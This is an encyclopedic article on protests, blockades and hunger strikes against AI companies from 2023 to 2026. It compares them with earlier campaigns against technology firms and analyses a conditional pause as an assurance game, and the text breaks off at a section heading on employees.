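# Protest, hunger strikes and civil disobedience against AI companies

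## Who protests against AI companies and what they ask for

Since May 2023, small groups of activists have marched on, blockaded and fasted outside the offices of the companies that build the most capable AI, mostly in San Francisco and London. A march of about 400 people is large for these protests. Most of the activists want the companies to pause or stop developing more powerful systems, which they believe could escape human control and kill everyone. Others object to the companies' current activities, including their political donations and military contracts, the automation of jobs, and the power and water that data centers use.

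Direct action means pressuring the target itself, with a rally, blockade or hunger strike outside its offices, instead of asking officials or courts to intervene. Civil disobedience is a deliberate, public and usually nonviolent breach of the law that aims to change a law, policy or practice. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) has a section on where the two overlap. For example, a lawful rally on the sidewalk outside an AI company is direct action, while sitting in its doorway and refusing to leave is both. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI.

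### Why the protesters fear extinction

The protesters' fear starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most mental work, which several of these companies say they aim to build. AI research is mental work, so a system good enough at it could improve its own design, use the improved version to make further improvements, and so on. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, sees early forms of it in companies whose systems automate parts of their own development. The loop could end in superintelligence, a system far beyond any human, which the protesters say nobody knows how to control. Stop AI, the most radical of the groups, argues that no experiment could prove such a system safe forever, and that humans have wiped out many less intelligent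 species. No technology could meet that standard of proof, and other protesters ask for less.

Protesters also cite insiders to support their case. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, told the campaign group PauseAI in February 2026 that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. PauseAI (2026) printed the remark in a press release without citing a survey to support it. The group offers stronger evidence in the same release, noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement warning of severe risk to humanity.

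Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disputes the alarm about AI. *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, in The Next Web, quotes him complaining of a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and calling tight control of AI a betrayal of American values. Other critics focus on the proposed remedy. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, and some suspect the big labs of wanting rules that keep smaller rivals out.

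### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked AI labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. PauseAI lists protests at Google DeepMind and OpenAI a few days before the May 23 protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where histories of the group often begin.

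PauseAI wants a temporary halt. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks all UN member states to sign a treaty and set up an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would have to approve large training runs and new deployments. The halt would cover any model that has more than a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to outperform GPT-4. It would end once developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that these conditions may never be met, in which case it says nobody should ever train such systems, and the pause would amount to a permanent ban.

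PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to be nonviolent and obey all applicable laws. They also promise to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. The reasons are partly strategic. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a protest signals how large and serious a constituency is, and that an organization would lose its credibility if it came across as a band of rebels. The two speak for the international body; PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership and approach.

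Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, uses nonviolent civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. Its members mostly block company entrances. UnHerd (2026) likens this approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with the older practice in AI safety of working with labs and think tanks. In February 2025, members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door, and a jury later convicted one of them for it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Stop AI's written position is that criminal records do not matter "if we're all dead." It also promises to condemn anyone who turns violent, and it expelled a co-founder, Sam Kirchner, in late 2025 after another leader accused Kirchner of punching him.

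Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, and disband the companies devoted to building them. It would start with a cap of 10^25 training operations, then lower it to 10^12. The group seems to have confused a rate with a total in choosing the lower figure. It compares 10^12 to the power of IBM's Watson computer, but Watson's rating is in operations per second, while a training cap limits total operations. A modern graphics card performs 10^12 operations in under a second. Read literally, the lower cap would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, although the group says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI.

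Stop the AI Race has organized marches in San Francisco since March 2026 under Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. Its single demand, Financial Express (2026) reports, is that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. By making the pause conditional, the group tries to get around the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined the July march, wrote that he came because the demand was specific and someone could meet it, and that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. The group has kept to marches so far, but describes them on its website as "just the start."

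QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a consumer boycott of ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited sums) supporting Donald Trump, Futurism reports. After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, protesters worried about fully autonomous weapons rallied at OpenAI's headquarters on March 3, according to Local News Matters (2026). In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower-support nonprofit Psst.org, QuitGPT's organizers say they are "not an anti-AI movement." They demand that OpenAI executives stop donating to Trump and to Big Tech super PACs, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

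QuitGPT's boycott is legal, but some of its allies use civil disobedience. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization founded in 2017, helped train the students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office on August 10, 2026. Common Dreams reported that more than 30 students joined the rally and cited Sunrise's count of 13 arrests. The students were protesting over jobs, water and political money.

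Ban RSI drew attention in November 2026 when it protested outside Anthropic over the company's first public sale of shares. Sydney von Arx, an activist with the group, called for a global ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing The Guardian. This demand is narrower than a pause because a company could in principle comply and still train larger models, as long as people did the research. The crowd chanted for "human control" and carried signs that spelled out RSI as "Really stupid idea," Africanews (2026) reported. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers took part. At noon, a separate group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four of its members, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

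### Two motives on the same march

People can be angry about AI's present harms without fearing extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still cancel a subscription over Brockman's donation. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years may, in turn, find a data center's water use trivial. The two camps have still overlapped for years. In February 2024, PauseAI protested outside OpenAI partly because the company had loosened its rules on military use.

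By 2026, protests routinely combined concerns about existential risk with concerns about current harms. PauseAI UK organized its February march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms of current AI products. PauseAI and QuitGPT members marched together in San Francisco in March, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. In July, marchers there cited rents, job cuts and environmental harm alongside existential risk, Financial Express reported. A nationwide protest in October, "Freeze AI Now," asked for a freeze on rapid development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About 30 people gathered in New York on the day of Anthropic's share sale, with slogans that included "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR,"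 according to UA.News.

Such alliances bring in more people but make their demands less clear. OpenAI could grant everything QuitGPT asks for and still train larger models, and a worldwide pause would not address Brockman's donation. Da Rui and Fournes take seriously the objection that a mass movement might drift into general hostility to AI, and say PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. Stop AI is less worried about breadth, and its proposal also includes bans on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and a right for each profession to vote AI tools out.

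### How protest is supposed to change anything

A few hundred people on a sidewalk cannot halt a training run themselves. They rely on news coverage to raise public concern, and on that concern to put pressure on lawmakers or the company's staff or executives until the company changes what it does, though any of these steps can fail.

Reporters may ignore a protest or cover it for the spectacle. PauseAI tells organizers that even a lone protester can have a big impact with some media attention, and advises against swear words on signs because the media often won't publish them. In August 2026, climate groups and QuitGPT sent protesters dressed as rogue AI agents to OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy." GeekWire still counted the national attention as a win, but readers who laugh at the costumes may learn little about data centers or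 a runaway AI race.

Coverage may also leave public opinion unchanged or turn people against the cause. PauseAI's guide for organizers says there is no evidence of a backlash unless a protest is violent, which is a confident claim given how much peaceful protest is also disruptive. The public may also agree already, in which case protests would not need to raise more concern. Stop AI cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72 percent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 percent wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence.

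Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians respond to voters who organize, write letters and remember the issue at an election, not to people who only express worry in polls. They write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Stop AI aims to mobilize 3.5 percent of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, because the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that campaigns that reach this share usually succeed. Her finding concerns campaigns to overthrow governments, so it is weak evidence that the same share could win a ban on a technology.

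Customers and employees can put pressure on AI companies without going through politicians. QuitGPT, which works through customers, claims to have caused more than 200,000 canceled subscriptions, a figure Psst.org did not verify. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing development. But Axios attributes the momentum behind a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities. Protests and alarming news tend to come at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect each had.

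Persuading an executive may not change anything. In January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, he answered "I think so", but that answer did not commit him to anything. The hunger striker Elliot Callender wants Anthropic to put its money into lobbying for a treaty, which would bind everyone. Tom's Hardware objects in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that cheating would be hard to spot, because training is physically almost invisible and needs only a data center with the right hardware.

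Stop AI writes that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. So far its blockades have ended when police arrived, and locking an office door does not shut down data centers elsewhere.

### Main actions, May 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Action | Numbers, and who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| May 19–23, 2023 | Protests at Google DeepMind (London), OpenAI (San Francisco) and Microsoft (Brussels) | – |
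| February 12, 2024 | PauseAI rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | – |
| May 13, 2024 | PauseAI protests before the AI summit in Seoul | Thirteen countries |
| October 21, 2024 | Stop AI calls a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate, San Francisco | – |
| February 22, 2025 | Stop AI members chain OpenAI's front door, San Francisco | – |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic (San Francisco) and Google DeepMind (London) | 30 days at Anthropic: Futurism |
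| February 28, 2026 | March past OpenAI, Google and Meta offices, London | More than 300: PauseAI, an organizer |
| March 3, 2026 | Rally at OpenAI over its Pentagon contract, San Francisco | – |
| March 21–22, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200: Trazzi, the organizer |
| July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | About 400: Financial Express |
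| August 10, 2026 | Students occupy the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office, Washington | 13 arrests: Sunrise, via Common Dreams |
| October 2026 | "Freeze AI Now" protests nationwide, including at OpenAI, San Francisco | – |
| November 19, 2026 | Ban RSI rally, then Stop AI blockade, at Anthropic, San Francisco | Four arrests: KTVU |
| Late November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic, San Francisco | Two people by the third day: Tom's Hardware |

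## Direct action against technology companies before AI safety activism

Workers and activists obstructed technology they objected to long before Stop AI chained a door, and some won concessions. The concessions seem to have depended less on how disruptive they were than on whom they could pressure, whether an employer, a supermarket or a city transit agency.

### Breaking and occupying machines

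The Luddites were skilled English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, mainly to protect their wages and trades. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) rejects the popular picture of them as enemies of all technology. The movement began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on rented frames for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Hosiers were cutting rates, and some were using wide frames to make "cut-ups," cheap stockings that less skilled workers could cut from flat cloth and sew together. The knitters wanted the old rates back and an end to cut-ups.

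The knitters escalated in steps, according to Randall (2006) in *Engines of Mischief*. In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed a part from the frames they objected to, which stopped the machines without ruining them. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on March 11 a crowd broke 50 frames. Two weeks later, a meeting of hosiers recommended that the whole trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. That agreement held for the summer but broke down in the autumn. More frame-breaking brought more concessions in November. Some hosiers offered an extra sixpence a pair for black silk stockings, but many others ignored the new terms.

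In a letter of February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate wrote that hosiers who paid the higher prices found that others undersold them in London. Nobody could hold the hosiers to a common price, and Randall notes that the local authorities were unwilling to press them. Stop the AI Race designed its conditional pause to address the same competitive problem.

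Parliament responded to the Luddites by making frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. The maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and courts transported five Nottinghamshire men under the older law. In January 1813, the authorities in Yorkshire hanged three men for the Luddite murder of a mill owner and, a week later, another 14 for an attack on a mill and related activities, according to The Victorian Web. The knitters also collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. Randall thinks that continuing violence, including the shooting of a hosier, helped the bill's opponents. Binfield does count some wage concessions among the reasons Luddism ended, along with spies, soldiers, cheaper food and the reopening of foreign trade.

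Around 1970, students and antiwar activists in North America targeted computers on university campuses, often over grievances that had little to do with computing. In early 1969, students in Montreal occupied the computer center of Sir George Williams University for two weeks over the university's handling of a racism complaint against a lecturer. The occupation ended with a fire, about $2 million in damage and 97 arrests, and the university later cleared the lecturer. In May 1970, occupiers at New York University demanded $100,000 in bail money for jailed Black Panthers in exchange for a government-owned computer. They did not get the money and left behind burning fuses.

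In February 1971, protesters at Stanford targeted a single computer program, which simulated amphibious landings. They occupied the computation center for a few hours until police cleared it, and Stanford later dismissed H. Bruce Franklin, a tenured English professor, partly for inciting the occupation. The worst attack had come in August 1970 at the University of Wisconsin. A bomb intended for the Army Mathematics Research Center killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who did not work there, but the center stayed open.

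### Pressure on buyers and regulators

In the 1990s, campaigners in Europe tried to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of fields and food. Some pulled up trial plots, and groups including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals soon followed. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004 because several member governments blocked them. People who destroyed crops risked prison, although in 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage to a field of GM maize.

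British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe during the mad cow epidemic, then had to admit a probable link to human deaths, so official reassurance about GM food carried little weight. Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients at little expense because they could still buy ordinary soy and maize. Nobody had shown that GM food made people ill, but the campaigners still persuaded governments to hold back the technology over harm it might do later.

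The San Francisco commuter bus blockades were named for Google but ended up putting pressure on a regulator. On December 9, 2013, a collective called Heart of the City surrounded a bus in the Mission District, where rents and evictions were rising. Mother Jones (2014) reported that private shuttles carried tech workers from the city to Silicon Valley and used public bus stops for free. The city's fine for using the stops without a permit was $271. Dreyer's *Google Bus Blockades for a Right to the City*, an organizer's account, says the group calculated a total of roughly $1 billion by multiplying that fine by about 7,100 stops a day over two years. The protesters wanted the industry to pay for its impact on the city, and the money to go to affordable housing, eviction defense and public transit.

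Participants risked little. On April 1, 2014, for example, 20 to 30 people held a bus for about 15 minutes and police arrested no one, according to KQED.

On January 6, 2014, within a month of the first blockade, the city announced that shuttle operators would pay $1 per stop in an 18-month trial, or about $1.5 million in all, KQED (2014) reported. The deal had been in the works for months, and METRO Magazine wrote that the blockades gave it "added urgency," so the protesters can more plausibly take credit for its timing than for the idea. Google then gave the city $6.8 million for two years of free transit for low-income young people. *From Google Buses to Google Youth Muni Passes* (Dawid, 2014) cites a report that the gift was part of a deal the mayor struck with Google after the protests.

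By 2017 the fee was $7.31 a stop and brought in $5.7 million a year, according to the *Commuter Shuttle Program 2017 Annual Status Report* (2018) from SFMTA, the city's transit agency. The money paid for the permit program, and none of it went to housing. The number of shuttles on the streets each day grew to about 450, from between 360 and 390 a year earlier. Housing and environmental advocates tried and failed to force an environmental review. When the agency made the program permanent in February 2017, one opponent called it "largely an illegal corporate giveaway," as quoted in KQED's *S.F. Agency Votes to Make 'Google Bus' Program Permanent*. But a Teamsters official credited the agency's labor rules with helping 500 of the 1,000 drivers to unionize.

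### Military and immigration contracts

Google's employees won the clearest victory over a technology company, though it did not last. Under Project Maven, Google supplied AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In spring 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She reportedly gave the employee backlash as the reason (Fox Business, *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash*).

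Google executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The employees had also asked for a clear policy on such work, and Google soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies, police and intelligence services.

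Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons staff had lost leverage. Layoffs had made organizing harder, and after Maven, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees used to organize. OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk."

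No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that Google and Amazon workers started in 2021, wants both companies to abandon Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. On April 16, 2024, dozens of Google employees sat in at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google fired 28 people, and the total passed 50 within days. The campaign said some of those fired had not taken part in the sit-ins, which Google denied. Google kept the contract, whose terms appear to prevent it from refusing service to particular government bodies. Unlike the Maven letter, the sit-ins gave Google grounds to fire employees.

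Microsoft made some concessions the following year. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) announced an outside review on August 15. Current and former employees had been disrupting company events since the spring to demand that it stop working for the Israeli military. A photograph in The National's *Microsoft disables services to unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) shows demonstrators at its Redmond campus in August. Police arrested some of them, and Microsoft fired several employees who took part in the protests.

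On September 25, Microsoft cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story. In his message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaching customer privacy, and did not mention the protests. He did acknowledge that many employees cared about the issue, so pressure from staff may have played a part. The protesters wanted a complete break, but Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplies other products to Israel's defense ministry, including for military purposes.

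Palantir's opponents got nothing comparable. On June 26, 2025, the campaign group Planet Over Profit and its allies blockaded the company's offices in New York and Palo Alto. They wanted it to stop building surveillance systems for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, and to stop working with the Israeli military. In New York, about 35 people linked arms across the entrance, and police arrested six. Police made no arrests in Palo Alto. Dodds counted 130 to 140 people there (*Protesters blockade Palantir's offices calling for an end to 'totalitarian police surveillance'*, 2025), while organizers estimated that 250 had come and gone. The Palo Alto protesters included members of Stop AI.

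The Palo Alto protesters also marched on a building where organizers said Palantir was holding a recruitment event, and claimed to have emptied it. Palantir did not confirm this. One organizer hoped to damage the company's image until graduates saw working there as "social suicide." That approach would take a long time to succeed, and Palantir kept its government work.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

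Four features might explain why some of these campaigns won more than others: a specific contract or product to cancel, participants inside the organization, a buyer or regulator open to pressure, and harm that people could already see.

| Campaign | Specific contract or product | Insiders | Buyer or regulator open to pressure | Visible present harm | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Yes | Yes | No; Parliament refused | Yes | Old prices, briefly |
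| Computer centers, 1969–71 | Sometimes | Yes | No | Mixed | Little or nothing |
| GM crops, 1990s | Yes | Few | Yes | No | Supermarket withdrawals; EU halt on approvals |
| Google buses, 2013–14 | Partly; use of bus stops | Few | Yes | Yes | Fees and a transit gift |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but abroad | Contract not renewed |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but abroad | None |
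| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but abroad | Some services cut off |
| Palantir, 2025 | Yes | Few | No | Yes | None |

A specific target did not guarantee success, since the campaigns against Nimbus and Palantir also had one. Visible harm predicted success even less well. The GM campaigners arguably won the most without any victims to show, while Palantir's critics won nothing even though they could point to deportations.

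Every campaign that won something had supporters inside the organization it targeted or could pressure a buyer or regulator. Palantir's opponents had neither advantage, because the company's customers wanted the work the protesters opposed. But inside support was not enough at Google in 2024 or in the university occupations.

How much a company would lose by giving way may matter as much as any of the four factors. Microsoft could drop a few services and keep the rest of its business with Israel's defense ministry. Google could let a small contract expire in 2018, even if it lost the growth it had expected. For Google, leaving Nimbus would have meant giving up its part of a far larger deal, possibly in breach of contract.

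Eight hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule, especially when four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways. Several entries in the table are judgment calls. These campaigns are also well known, and many that failed left little trace. Some of the concessions had other causes too, such as the mad cow epidemic and The Guardian's reporting.

With those limits, the comparison is discouraging for anyone demanding a pause in AI development. A pause would stop a frontier developer's central work, a far greater loss than dropping a contract, and the harm a pause is meant to prevent has not happened. The GM campaign also warned of harm that had not happened and still won, but through supermarkets and governments. QuitGPT's narrower demands, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, are closer to those of the Maven letter.

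## Marches and rallies outside company offices

Before 2026, lawful rallies at AI companies often targeted one company's practices, much as the Maven letter had targeted one contract. At the San Francisco marches of 2026, protesters asked every company to promise to pause if the others did.

### Early rallies

After PauseAI's first small protests in May 2023, activists rallied outside Meta's San Francisco office that September. Meta lets people download its Llama models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The protesters argued that releasing weights is irreversible because Meta can't recall the copies if a model turns out to be dangerous. In February 2024, activists rallied at OpenAI, a month after the company removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy. They wanted OpenAI to turn away military clients.

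On June 30, 2025, PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking its promises on safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. PauseAI (2025) demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for publishing safety evaluations, and name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release. Google could have agreed to all three demands without slowing its research.

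Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, a report in the local newspaper, opened with the protesters' warning that everybody could be wiped out. One man, who had flown in from Philadelphia, said AI would "kill you and your kids." PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. Its sign-up page listed 100 people as going, which measures interest rather than attendance.

Stop AI also held lawful rallies. It announced a peaceful two-hour protest at OpenAI on July 25, 2025, under the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025).

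PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held a larger march in London on February 28, 2026, with more than 300 people by PauseAI's count.

### The San Francisco marches of 2026

Stop the AI Race held its first march on Saturday, March 21. The event page from Stop The AI Race (2026) listed a route from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, with speeches at each, and then to Dolores Park. The marchers wanted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI to commit to the conditional pause. Protesters had asked the same of Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind in September 2025, and he had since said he was open to it. The organizers also cited Amodei's remark that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race.

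The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Will Fithian, a Berkeley professor. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days, also marched, Futurism reported.

Michaël Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The event page shows that 189 people "went," but this probably counts registrations and would miss anyone who used a second site that the organizers offered for anonymous sign-ups. Campbell (2026), in the local television report *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported only "dozens" outside Anthropic, but the march began there, so others may have joined later.

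The second march, on Saturday, July 11, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi said 13 groups would take part. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy," his joking name for the AI safety community, and half from groups such as opponents of data centers. The crowd included students, AI professionals and longtime residents, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relays reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle. Aleesa Carbo, a student on a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, doubted that demonstrations alone would be enough but hoped they would prompt people to contact their representatives.

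The July demand explicitly included China. Under it, people could keep using existing AI systems, but companies would stop training larger and more capable ones, and their researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. Trazzi led profane chants against Altman and Amodei, Financial Express reported, but the novelist Robin Sloan found the mood "goofy and polite" and enjoyed the marching band.

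Reports of the July turnout range from over 200 (the Chronicle) to 400 (Financial Express, which does not say who counted). Hunter (2026), who photographed the march for a local news site, reported only "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds." The Chronicle's figure and Sloan's suggest that the turnout was closer to 200 than 400.

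Trazzi called the third march, on Thursday, September 17, a "rapid-response" protest. Amodei and Altman had just asked for government help in slowing AI development, and Washington had not acted. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that the march would fall on the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference. Altman and Amodei were among the speakers at the conference, which brought about 43,000 people to the city, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

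The marchers went from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose office is next to the conference, and then to City Hall. They asked Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency. Trazzi's announcement also called on the city to enforce a pause on frontier development within its limits. A city government is easier to reach than a federal one, but AI companies can train their models in data centers elsewhere. The bus blockades had put pressure on San Francisco's transit agency, but in that case the city controlled the bus stops.

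Africanews reported "dozens" of marchers in September, and Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen in a local television report, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

About two dozen people also came to OpenAI's office on Tuesday, October 20, KQED reported. They were taking part in a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, organized by the nonprofit Irreplaceable. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions had launched the group in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United and the Women's March among the partners.

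Turnout does not show a clear trend. The marches of early and mid-2026 were probably larger than any before them, but at the low end of the estimates, July's was about the same size as March's. The two autumn protests were far smaller, but both fell on workdays, while the three largest marches were all on Saturdays. Trazzi also organized the September march within days. The day of the week and the short notice may explain the drop better than a loss of interest, since alarm about AI was hardly lower in September, when the heads of two leading labs were asking for a slowdown.

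### The conditional pause as a game

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but it might be willing to pause if they did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the others do.

The table below shows the choice for two companies, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

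| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, because a lead is worth less to A than avoiding the danger. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Both companies would prefer the pause, but they can get stuck in the race because neither trusts the other to stop.

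In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever the other company does. The table would become a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing against a paused company rose from 3 to 5. Axios calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma on the grounds that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both the original table and the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a company would still want to race once its rivals had stopped, which is in effect what the marchers were asking the chief executives.

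In the assurance game, A pauses if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 50 percent, pausing is worth 2 on average (half of 4) and racing is worth 2.5 (halfway between 3 and 2), so A races. If a public promise from B raises that estimate to 80 percent, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A pauses.

But A has reason to doubt the promise. Even if B plans to race, B wants A to pause, because B then gets 3 instead of 2, so a company that means to cheat would make the same promise as an honest one. The promise is more credible if breaking it carries a penalty. Making it in public helps, because staff, customers and lawmakers can hold the company to it. If a company loses 2 points for breaking its promise, the payoff in the prisoner's dilemma for racing against a company that has paused falls from 5 to 3, and the game becomes an assurance game again.

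A company that races in secret takes that loss only if someone catches it. With the same numbers, a secret racer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 minus 2 times its chance of being caught, so pausing, which gets it 4, is better only if that chance is above 50 percent. This makes verification very important. The marchers' demand applies only if other labs "credibly" pause, and without an agreed way to check, any company could say that its rivals had not.

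An earlier version of the March event page mentioned independent auditors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into American and Chinese labs to monitor all their research, not just their large training runs. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

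Anthropic has come close to what the marchers want. In a passage that Sloan quotes, its research institute wrote that if verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided other leading developers verifiably did the same. Trazzi objects that expecting to pause is not a commitment. The statement suggests Anthropic prefers a joint pause to racing ahead, but the word "expect" makes it easy to back out.

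A pause is harder to achieve when more companies are involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have four rivals in that group. Suppose that each rival is 90 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, and that the pause fails if even one keeps racing. The chance that all four pause is about 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds that a company would need in the invented table. Adding two Chinese developers lowers the chance to 53 percent.

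American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, Axios reported. A conditional promise avoids this because it binds no one until Chinese companies stop too. But American chief executives could therefore all make the promise and never have to keep it. PauseAI argues that China should want a treaty with enough enforcement to guarantee that other countries stop, and says China was the only country to raise the possibility of a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Its argument works only if China's government also prefers a joint pause to taking the lead.

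### The appeal to employees

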